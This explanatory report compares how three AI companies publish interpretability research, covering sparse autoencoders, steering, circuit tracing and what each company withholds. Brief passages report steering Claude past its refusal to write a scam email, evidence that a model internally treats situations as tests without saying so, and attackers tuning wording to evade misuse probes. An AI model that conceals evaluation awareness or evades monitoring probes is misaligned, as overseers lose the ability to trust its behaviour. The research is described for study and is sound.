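# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their interpretability research, and what they withhold

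## What interpretability research produces and what a company can hold back

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Most of it now concerns large language models, programs that process text in tokens (words or pieces of words) using billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights, but not the rules the finished model follows, and reading the weights explains very little. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules by running the model and recording what happens inside it, which requires the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma, but companies usually don't release the weights of their production models, the ones they sell or serve to users. So most of what outsiders know about the insides of Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini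 is what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have decided to publish.

All three companies employ interpretability researchers. Anthropic describes its Interpretability team's research as a foundation for AI safety. The team started by mapping internal mechanisms and now increasingly applies its methods to real models, for instance to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it actually computes. Google DeepMind has a Language Model Interpretability Team, whose output includes *Gemma Scope* (2024), an online demonstration for beginners. OpenAI defines interpretability more broadly. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) includes any method that helps explain why a model produced a given output, such as reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI calls the study of a model's internal computations mechanistic interpretability,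 and all three companies do this kind of work.

### Activations and features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute numbers that it adds to the list. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. All three companies' language models are transformers, in which the list stays the same length from layer to layer. That length is the residual width. Recording activations takes a lot of storage. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model, fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, according to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind Google DeepMind's demonstration.

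Most of the numbers in the list do not stand for anything recognisable on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Anthropic model in which a single neuron (one such number) responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because any one stretch of text involves very few of the concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations (particular combinations of neurons) that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept.

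A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into feature values $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Wf + b$$

If $x$ has $n$ numbers, $f$ has $M$, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value, and then adds a constant $b$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity small:

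$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

In this formula, which is Google DeepMind's version, the squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation lies from the original, and $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero features, each of which adds $\lambda$ to the loss. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalised the size of the feature values instead of their number. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest values.

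A made-up example with two-number activations and three features shows the trade-off. The feature directions are (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal wording and (0.6, 0.8) for bridges, and $b$ is (0.5, 0.5). Three directions share a space with room for only two independent ones, which is a small example of superposition. A token produces the activation $x$ = (3.6, 4.4). A simple encoder subtracts $b$ to get (3.1, 3.9), then measures how far the result extends along each direction, getting 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If the encoder zeroes everything below 4, then $f$ = (0, 0, 4.98), and bridges is the only active feature. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5), or about (3.49, 4.48), and the squared error is about 0.02.

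Keeping French at 3.1 and legal wording at 3.9 would have rebuilt $x$ exactly, but with two active features. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 for the bridge-only answer and 0.2 for the exact answer, so training favours the bridge-only answer. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so training favours the exact answer. Real SAEs work the same way, but $x$ has thousands of numbers, and Anthropic's largest SAE of 2024 had about 34 million features.

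Training produces features without names. Researchers add labels such as "bridges" afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and sometimes no word fits. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that many of its features were still hard to interpret.

### Circuits, probes and steering

A list of active features shows which concepts a model represents at some point in a text, but researchers also want to know how one concept leads to another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". Amodei calls such a group of connected features a circuit. To follow features through a component of the model, researchers can use a transcoder,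 a tool similar to an SAE that imitates what the component does, not just what it contains.

In their sparse-circuits work, OpenAI researchers traced a circuit in full, though in a small model they had trained to have very few connections. The circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model holds single quotes in one channel and double quotes in another. An early layer converts these into one signal for the presence of a quote and another for its type. A later attention step, which moves information between tokens, finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

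Claude is far too large for that kind of completeness, but researchers can still intervene in its computation and watch the result. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and an internal pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

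The spider experiment is an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or suppressing its activations. In its simplest form, researchers replace the activations $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Anthropic did something similar to produce "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, that mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

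A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ that separates examples with the property from those without it. Training a probe requires labels, unlike training an SAE, but SAE features can also serve as probes. *Circuits Updates* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions using SAE features found in one worrying transcript this way to monitor others.

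### Levels of disclosure

A single piece of this research leaves a company with a number of separate things that it could publish.

| Level | What the company would release | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A statement of what the researchers observed | Cite it, or argue with it |
| Method | The formulas and the procedure | Try the same idea on another model |
| Hyperparameters | Settings chosen before training, such as $\lambda$, the number of features and the layer | Repeat the work without guessing |
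| Code | The software for training and analysis | Repeat it without rewriting everything |
| Trained tools | The finished SAEs, transcoders or probes | Skip the cost of training them |
| Data | The text or activations behind the tools | Retrain them, or look for flaws in the source material |
| Model weights | The model under study | Check the finding on the same model |

Companies publish their findings in papers, blog posts and system cards. A system card is a report released with a new model that covers its abilities, the tests run on it and its risks. An artefact is anything a company releases besides the text of a paper, such as code, trained tools, data, demonstrations or weights.

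*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a recent Anthropic paper, is much more open at some levels than at others. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They published findings about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, including evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes internally represents a situation as a test without its output mentioning this. The paper describes the method in detail and includes the full prompts, but the hyperparameters are incomplete. For example, it identifies the layer only as "middle-to-late". It describes the data roughly, as about 95% text resembling pretraining data and the rest transcripts from earlier Claude models. The published training code and trained tools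 are for open models, and Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

An outsider can therefore test whether the method works on Gemma but cannot check its results on Claude. Paying for access to Claude does not allow this check, because the public API returns text and no activations. Even the behaviour may not be reproducible through the API. One of the paper's experiments, on whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers when its prompt rewards them, "appears non-replicable on the public API".

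For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper behind its quotation-mark circuit, OpenAI released the weights and extracted circuits of every sparse model in the experiments, along with visualisation code. Those models are much smaller than frontier models and were made for research, so the release gave away no product. A company can also publish some fine details and withhold others. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind published hyperparameters, including the learning rate, and released the trained SAEs, for a model whose weights were already public. It described the training text only as coming from the same distribution as the pretraining data of an earlier Gemma.

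Some levels also give each other away. The decoder matrix $W$ has one row for every number in $x$, so anyone who downloads an SAE can read off the residual width of the model it belongs to, and the width helps reveal the model's size. A company that wants the size to stay secret has a reason to keep the SAE too. Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in its 2024 SAE paper. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outside researcher had to guess at the width: about 12,000 if Sonnet shared GPT-3's architecture, or about 8,200 if it was closer to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The post's interest was in the ratio of features to width, which for Anthropic's largest SAE comes to roughly 2,800 on one guess and 4,100 on the other. (An SAE for Claude would also be of limited use to outsiders, who have no Claude activations to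 feed it. Lieberum and colleagues make this complaint about SAEs for proprietary models in general.)

### Reasons for not publishing

Some gaps in the public record may exist because preparing a release takes money and staff time, not because a company wants secrecy. SAEs can be expensive to produce. Training the more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope's main release took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of saved activations. The trained tools that Anthropic released for open models in 2026 were cheaper, but the main training stage for one of them, on Gemma 3 27B, still took a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Expense is a good explanation of why a company would not build a set of tools for outsiders from scratch, but a weaker one of why it would withhold an SAE it had already trained for its own use, since the remaining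 work is tidying code, writing documentation and hosting files.

Researchers also leave results unpublished because they judge them not worth a paper. Anthropic publishes its *Circuits Updates* partly to share such results. In the June 2026 issue, the team includes minor points it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about" and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Presumably the team considers other results too minor even for these updates, and outsiders cannot distinguish those from results that the company suppressed.

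A company that deliberately withholds information does so for hazard or commercial reasons. Hazard reasons apply when the information could help someone cause harm or could speed up dangerous AI development. For example, a company might withhold a probe that guards against misuse, since an attacker with a copy could search for wording that gets past it. The reasons are commercial when the information would help competitors or hurt the company's products or reputation. Either kind can come up in publication review, the internal approvals a paper needs before it can be shared outside the company.

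A company could have commercial reasons to withhold interpretability research beyond protecting the secrets of the model under study. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially for "a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions. He made the remark partly to push rival companies to invest more in the field, and it does not mention withholding anything.

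Safety and competitive reasons for withholding information are hard to separate in practice, and the companies do not always try. Templeton and colleagues left out Claude 3 Sonnet's size, removed the units from certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) because, they wrote, the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". In giving this explanation, they did not claim that the features themselves are dangerous or valuable, or say which reason applied to which omission. It would be difficult for an outsider to tell, because a model's size is useful to a competitor and to a reckless developer in much the same way.

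## Three sparse autoencoder releases of 2024, compared item by item

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published large-scale work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between May and July 2024. Researchers already knew that SAEs could find recognisable features in small models, as Anthropic had shown for a one-layer transformer eight months before the first of these releases. Nobody had shown that the method would work on the much larger models that companies sell. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet (21 May), Gao and colleagues to GPT-4 (6 June), and Lieberum and colleagues throughout the open-weight Gemma 2 (31 July). All three teams used nearly the same technique within 71 days, so the differences between their releases probably don't come from changes in what the field knew.

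The teams also talked to each other. Gao and colleagues tested their method against Anthropic's recipe and an SAE design that Google DeepMind researchers had published earlier that year. They thanked Trenton Bricken, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, for feedback on a draft, and Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope, for discussions. In mid-2024, the companies showed little sign of keeping their methods secret from one another.

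### Models and training scale

Anthropic studied version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released on 4 March and still in use, unchanged, when the paper came out. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, on activations from the model's middle layer. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

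Feature counts can overstate what an SAE has learned, because some features never switch on. The Anthropic team counted a feature as dead if it stayed off throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had only about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million features, and Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five sixths of the way through the network. By Anthropic's definition, only 7% of the features were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's SAE, which was nominally twice the size. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their tests. Two changes to training accounted for most of the reduction. Gao and colleagues initialized each feature's encoder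 and decoder to point in the same direction, and they added a second loss term that trains dead features to predict the error the live ones leave. They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, a much older OpenAI model with public weights, and on a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture.

Google DeepMind prioritized coverage over the size of each SAE. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer and sublayer (a component within a layer) of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, an average of about 75,000 each, though Lieberum and colleagues warned that many of the features probably overlap. Each SAE is much smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest, but researchers can use the full set to follow a concept from layer to layer, which a single SAE at one layer does not allow.

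Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the computing power used to generate the labels that model learned from. OpenAI gave a token count but no total for computing power. Templeton and colleagues gave neither. They explained how they chose the number of training steps for their largest SAE but did not give the number.

### Findings

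Anthropic's main finding was that its commercial model Claude has features for quite abstract concepts, and that changing those features changes the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they suppressed it on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

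Anthropic's team also looked for features related to safety, and an appendix lists about 90 of them, including features for deception, biological weapons and seizing power. Amplifying some of these could override Claude's training. For example, Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but with a scam-email feature set to ten times its highest observed value, it wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000. The team cautioned that such features are unsurprising in a model trained on so much text about crime and betrayal, and that it had not shown that any of them were useful for safety.

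OpenAI's main result was about training SAEs, and it was more mathematical. Gao and colleagues found that the error of an SAE trained on GPT-4 follows a formula:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number allowed to be active at once, and $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. The six decimals are constants that the researchers fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs and published in full. With $k$ = 32 and 131,072 features, the first term is about 0.22 and the second about 0.20, for an error of 0.42. With 16.8 million features, the first term falls to 0.10 and the error to 0.30. The second term does not contain $n$, so no number of features would bring the error below 0.20 at this $k$. The researchers suspected that part of the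 activations is close to unstructured noise. (The formula describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. OpenAI did not have the computing power to do that for its largest SAE, so 0.30 is a prediction.)

These constants are exact numbers about a secret model, but they describe how hard its activations are to compress, not its size. Anthropic ran a similar analysis and reported that loss falls roughly as a power law with computing power, but it gave no fitted formula.

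OpenAI published less on safety. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found features for profanity and for child sexual content, and suppressing the profanity feature made the model swear less. They did not report steering GPT-4. In its announcement, OpenAI said it planned to test features for monitoring and steering its frontier models.

Gemma Scope's contribution was the SAEs themselves. They use a design called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value passes a threshold. Lieberum and colleagues published each SAE's scores on standard quality measures. They wanted to help researchers outside industry, few of whom could afford to train a set like this. Their announcement gives examples of single features, such as one that responds to idioms like "hit the nail on the head", but they left most of the discoveries to others. Google DeepMind has since released a successor for the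 whole Gemma 3 family. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes this successor as combining SAEs with transcoders.

### Stated limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted that their SAEs had missed most of what the models represent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. From this, the researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion working features. They thought a full set would probably have orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

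Gao and colleagues used a different measure of what their SAE had missed. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. The resulting predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On a measure that other researchers had used, the same SAE scores 98.2%. That measure compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. The OpenAI team put the 98.2% figure in a footnote and explained why they did not trust it.

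OpenAI's researchers also wrote that a large share of their features' randomly sampled activations did not fit a single concept, especially in GPT-4. They added that the 64-token passages they used throughout may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, and that full coverage might take billions or trillions of features. Google DeepMind's announcement is more promotional, but even there Lieberum and colleagues say only that they hope SAEs find the features a model really uses.

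These admitted limitations also reduce what a company could lose by publishing. A competitor could learn something about Claude or GPT-4 from an incomplete and partly unreadable set of features from one layer, but far too little to explain how either model works.

### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as its paper, Anthropic let the public talk on its website to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered by turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

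The method that Templeton and colleagues describe for doing this takes an activation $x$ and splits it into the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error that is left over. They fix the chosen feature at a value $c$ in place of its natural value $f_i$, rebuild $\hat{x}$, and add the error back unchanged. Since the reconstruction is a sum of feature directions, only one term in it changes, and the new activation is

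$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Suppose the highest value anyone has observed for the bridge feature is 5, and the researchers set $c$ to ten times that. On a word about pasta, where $f_i$ = 0, they add 50 units of "Golden Gate Bridge". On the name of the bridge itself, where $f_i$ = 5, they add 45. They do this for every token. In the paper, the tenfold setting made Claude identify itself as the bridge. Settings around a hundred times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

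Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that introduced the demonstration, said that the model would, for example, suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll and write a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model that tells the cook to "gently wipe any fog away" before pouring on the chocolate. The demonstration ended after 24 hours.

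Anthropic said it wanted "to let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". The demonstration was good publicity and also provided some evidence, since anyone with access could check that the feature had roughly the effect the paper reported, without relying on examples the researchers had picked. But people could test only one harmless feature, at a strength Anthropic had chosen. They could not turn up the features for deception or dangerous code, which the same page mentions, and they could see text but not activations. After the demonstration closed, only the conversations people had saved were left to study.

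### What each company released

OpenAI has two columns in the table because it treated its two models very differently.

| Item | Anthropic: Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI: GPT-4 | OpenAI: GPT-2 small | Google DeepMind: Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Hyperparameters | Some, including SAE sizes and penalty strength | Many, including batch size and optimiser settings | Many, including batch size and optimiser settings | Published, including learning rate |
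| Code | None with the paper | None specific to GPT-4 | Released | Mishax, a tool built for the team's own work, and a tutorial |
| Trained SAEs | Withheld | Withheld | Released | Released, more than 400 |
| Feature browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the website Neuronpedia |
| Layer studied | "Halfway through the model" | Five sixths of the way through | Mainly layer 8 of 12 | Every layer of 2B and 9B, some of 27B |
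| Residual width | Withheld | Withheld | 768 | Public, through the weights |
| Training data for the SAEs | Described as similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data | Amount only | Amount only | Described as matching an earlier Gemma's pretraining data |
| Model weights | Withheld | Withheld | Public | Public |

Anthropic's paper describes its method in detail. Templeton and colleagues give the equations for the SAE and its loss, the procedure for scaling activations beforehand, and the penalty strength (5). They refer readers to an earlier update for more on training, but give no learning rate for the final SAEs. In the web version, readers can click a feature's identification number to see passages that activate it, and can explore maps that place related features near each other. The passages come from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, rather than Anthropic's internal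 training data, so outsiders can judge many of the labels without seeing what Claude was trained on.

The paper's only general statement about withholding is that Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Its examples do not include the trained SAEs or the code. The examples follow the words "such as", so the statement may well cover the SAEs too, but the researchers never say so. For safety considerations in publishing, they refer the reader to *Core Views on AI Safety*, a general essay by the company.

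Anthropic's team explained some smaller omissions. They did not link to example passages for one feature related to drugs, abuse and slurs because the passages "contain rather unpleasant content". They moved the features for racism and other hatred to an appendix because the text that activates them is so offensive. For privacy, they also removed a real person's name from an error message that Claude had made up. These examples make the lack of an explanation for withholding the SAEs more noticeable.

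The code may be missing because it was tied to Anthropic's internal systems. According to the paper's list of contributions, the work relied on a custom system for managing jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, and on tools for recording activations from Claude and injecting new ones. Anthropic would have had to separate the SAE code from these systems before releasing it. This explanation does not apply to the trained SAEs, which are just large files of numbers.

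OpenAI was more open about what it withheld but explained less about why. Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that they are releasing code and SAEs "for open-source models", and OpenAI offered the feature viewer to give a sense of what the GPT-4 features might mean. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives a reason for keeping the GPT-4 SAEs private. The paper also avoids absolute numbers that would describe GPT-4. The researchers give the layer as a fraction, as Anthropic's did, so readers cannot work out how many layers GPT-4 has. One hyperparameter should be a power of two close to half the residual width, but the example value they give, 512, is for GPT-2 small.

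The large size of the SAE files is not a convincing reason for withholding them. If GPT-4's activation vectors contain roughly 12,000 numbers, as GPT-3's do (OpenAI has not published the real figure), its 16-million-feature SAE has nearly 400 billion parameters (16 million × 12,000 × 2). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which also contains hundreds of billions of parameters, spread over many files. OpenAI also had smaller GPT-4 SAEs, with around 131,000 and one million features, and did not release those either. Anthropic could have released its one-million-feature SAE and withheld the two larger ones.

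Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team behind the paper and are among its authors, had already left the company when it came out. The acknowledgements include thanks to another colleague for supporting the work after they left. There is no evidence that their departure affected what OpenAI released, but it makes the paper a less typical example of how the company publishes.

### Open weights and full releases

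In these three projects, the companies released trained SAEs for the models with public weights (Gemma 2 and GPT-2 small) and withheld them for the models without (Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4). The other items in the table divide less clearly along this line. All three companies published their methods and a way to browse features, including for the closed models.

OpenAI's release is the best evidence that the decision to publish SAEs depends on whether the model's own weights are public. In the same paper, the same researchers applied the same method to GPT-2 small, whose weights are public, and GPT-4, whose weights are not, and OpenAI published only the SAEs for GPT-2 small. Differences in culture between companies cannot explain that. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 small is also old, tiny and commercially unimportant, so its SAEs took little compute to train and were easy to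 share.

Google DeepMind's release is weaker evidence, because the decision to share probably came before the choice of model. Lieberum and colleagues set out to make tools for other researchers and hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", so they had to use a model that outsiders could run. Anthropic's team wanted to know whether SAEs would work on a production model and whether they would find anything relevant to safety. OpenAI's team wanted a reliable recipe and better ways to measure quality. Both teams could meet their aims without giving outsiders any SAEs.

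With only three projects, whose aims differ so much, the pattern also fits more than one motive. A company might withhold an SAE for a closed model because the SAE would reveal the residual width, because someone could misuse it if the model's weights ever leaked, or because hardly anyone outside the company could use it. For an open-weight model, the width is already public, anyone who can pay to train an SAE can find the features, and outsiders have a use for the result. Any of these motives would therefore lead to the releases that happened. An SAE released for a closed model, or deliberately withheld for an open-weight model, would help to distinguish the motives, but none of the three companies did either in this work.

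## Anthropic's record: the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability papers on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opened in December 2021, the company's first year. It has more than fifty entries, including the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The name comes from the Circuits thread, a series that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. In that series, Chris Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, wrote about image-recognition models. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and the new site took the same approach to transformers. Its index still lists the Distill series as the work it builds on.

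The Thread's papers have kept Distill's format of long web pages with interactive figures. The July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" in Claude, for example, has at least 88 figures and lets readers pick a token in a prompt to see which words the researchers' tool found there at each layer.

In May 2023 the team began publishing Circuits Updates, less formal collections of short results, like those shared at a lab meeting. The June 2024 issue covers the team's tests of two SAE designs, including the "keep the $k$ largest" design that OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. In the May 2026 issue, Anthropic researchers report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Notes like these are mainly useful to people who train SAEs, including those at rival companies.

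### Publishing without peer review

No journal or conference decides what goes on the Thread. Anthropic can post a result as soon as it is ready, at any length. It also controls the launch. The company promoted the workspace paper with a plain-language post and a video, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) covered it the same day, noting that the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times. (The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.)

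Anthropic forgoes formal peer review when it publishes in the Thread. Anonymous reviewers can insist on a missing experiment or recommend rejection, and some journals require authors to share code and data. The team sometimes also posts a paper to a preprint server, but this doesn't involve peer review either. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, cites one such copy. Peer review would not have solved the biggest problem for outsiders, which is that they can't rerun the experiments without access to Claude's activations. Referees rarely rerun experiments, and they would have needed Anthropic to give them the same access.

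As a partial substitute, Anthropic invited outside experts to respond publicly to the workspace paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that the workspace paper draws on. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the paper was still changing. In their first draft, they objected that Anthropic had not demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way that information enters awareness in the brain. The final paper adds an analysis of this point, in which early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous and later layers quickly settle on one reading.

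Good refereeing produces changes like that. But Anthropic chose the commentators, none of them could block publication, and Dehaene and Naccache had some stake in the paper because it presented their theory as useful. Researchers from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, were more reserved. They accepted that some of Claude's representations are specially accessible but were not convinced that these form one unified system.

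### Entries by year and type

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, lists 54 entries up to 28 July 2026, plus a link to the old Distill series. This section sorts the entries into types based on their titles and one-line descriptions, and a few informal notes could fit either of two types.

| Year | Research papers and notes | Circuits Updates | Essays | Tools and teaching material | Total |
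|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 2026 (to 28 July) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

More than a third of all entries are Circuits Updates, so the team has written fewer papers than the totals suggest. The Updates account for almost all of the growth from 2023 to 2024. The growth in 2025 came from research, though two of that year's twelve items link to posts on Anthropic's alignment blog and several others are short preliminary notes.

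The feed has no entries between 19 December 2025 and 2 April 2026, a gap of 104 days. It had three longer gaps, of 111 to 113 days, in early 2022, late 2022 and late 2023. Anthropic was also releasing interpretability work elsewhere during the recent gap. In January 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the interpretability tools site Neuronpedia, announced new collaborations with Anthropic. The dates alone can't show whether the recent gap reflects new secrecy or something else.

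The one-line descriptions also show that the site includes some results on sensitive subjects. The Thread has a 2024 note comparing ways to build classifiers for harmful content, and the April 2025 Updates include work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

### From toy models to Claude

Most of the Thread's early papers studied models that outsiders could rebuild. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) analyzed small transformers, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used even simpler networks, and Bricken and colleagues trained their 2023 SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic was already preparing to study large models, and one of the Thread's first entries describes Garcon, its internal software for doing so.

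The team moved to a commercial model with its 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The main papers of 2025 studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the three research papers of 2026 all studied recent versions of Claude. The team still uses toy models to test its own methods. In August 2025, for example, it published a toy model that shows how transcoders can misrepresent what a model does, less than five months after publishing a major paper that relied on transcoders.

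This shift made the findings more relevant to safety but much harder to check, because outsiders can't access Claude's activations. How much outsiders can do with the later papers therefore depends on the tools released with them.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed chains of features through a model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and contributes to that layer's output and the outputs of all later layers. More precisely, it imitates each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the component that processes each token separately. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature values at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

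$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where each $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is a matrix that training adjusts. Swapping these imitations in for the real MLPs gives a "replacement model" made of features. The team tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same token half the time.

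To explain a particular answer, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. The effect of one feature on another is then a product, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the value of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". With made-up numbers, a "Digital" feature with value 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say DAG" feature contributes 2, and an "Analytics" feature with value 3 and a connection of 1 contributes 3, for a total of 5.

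An attribution graph shows all these contributions and can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model selects possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse.

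Ameisen and colleagues openly describe their method's weaknesses. The graphs show what information attention moves between tokens but not why. Even when the replacement model's outputs match the original model's, it may work differently. When the team altered features in the original model, the results mostly agreed with the graphs.

### Emotion concepts

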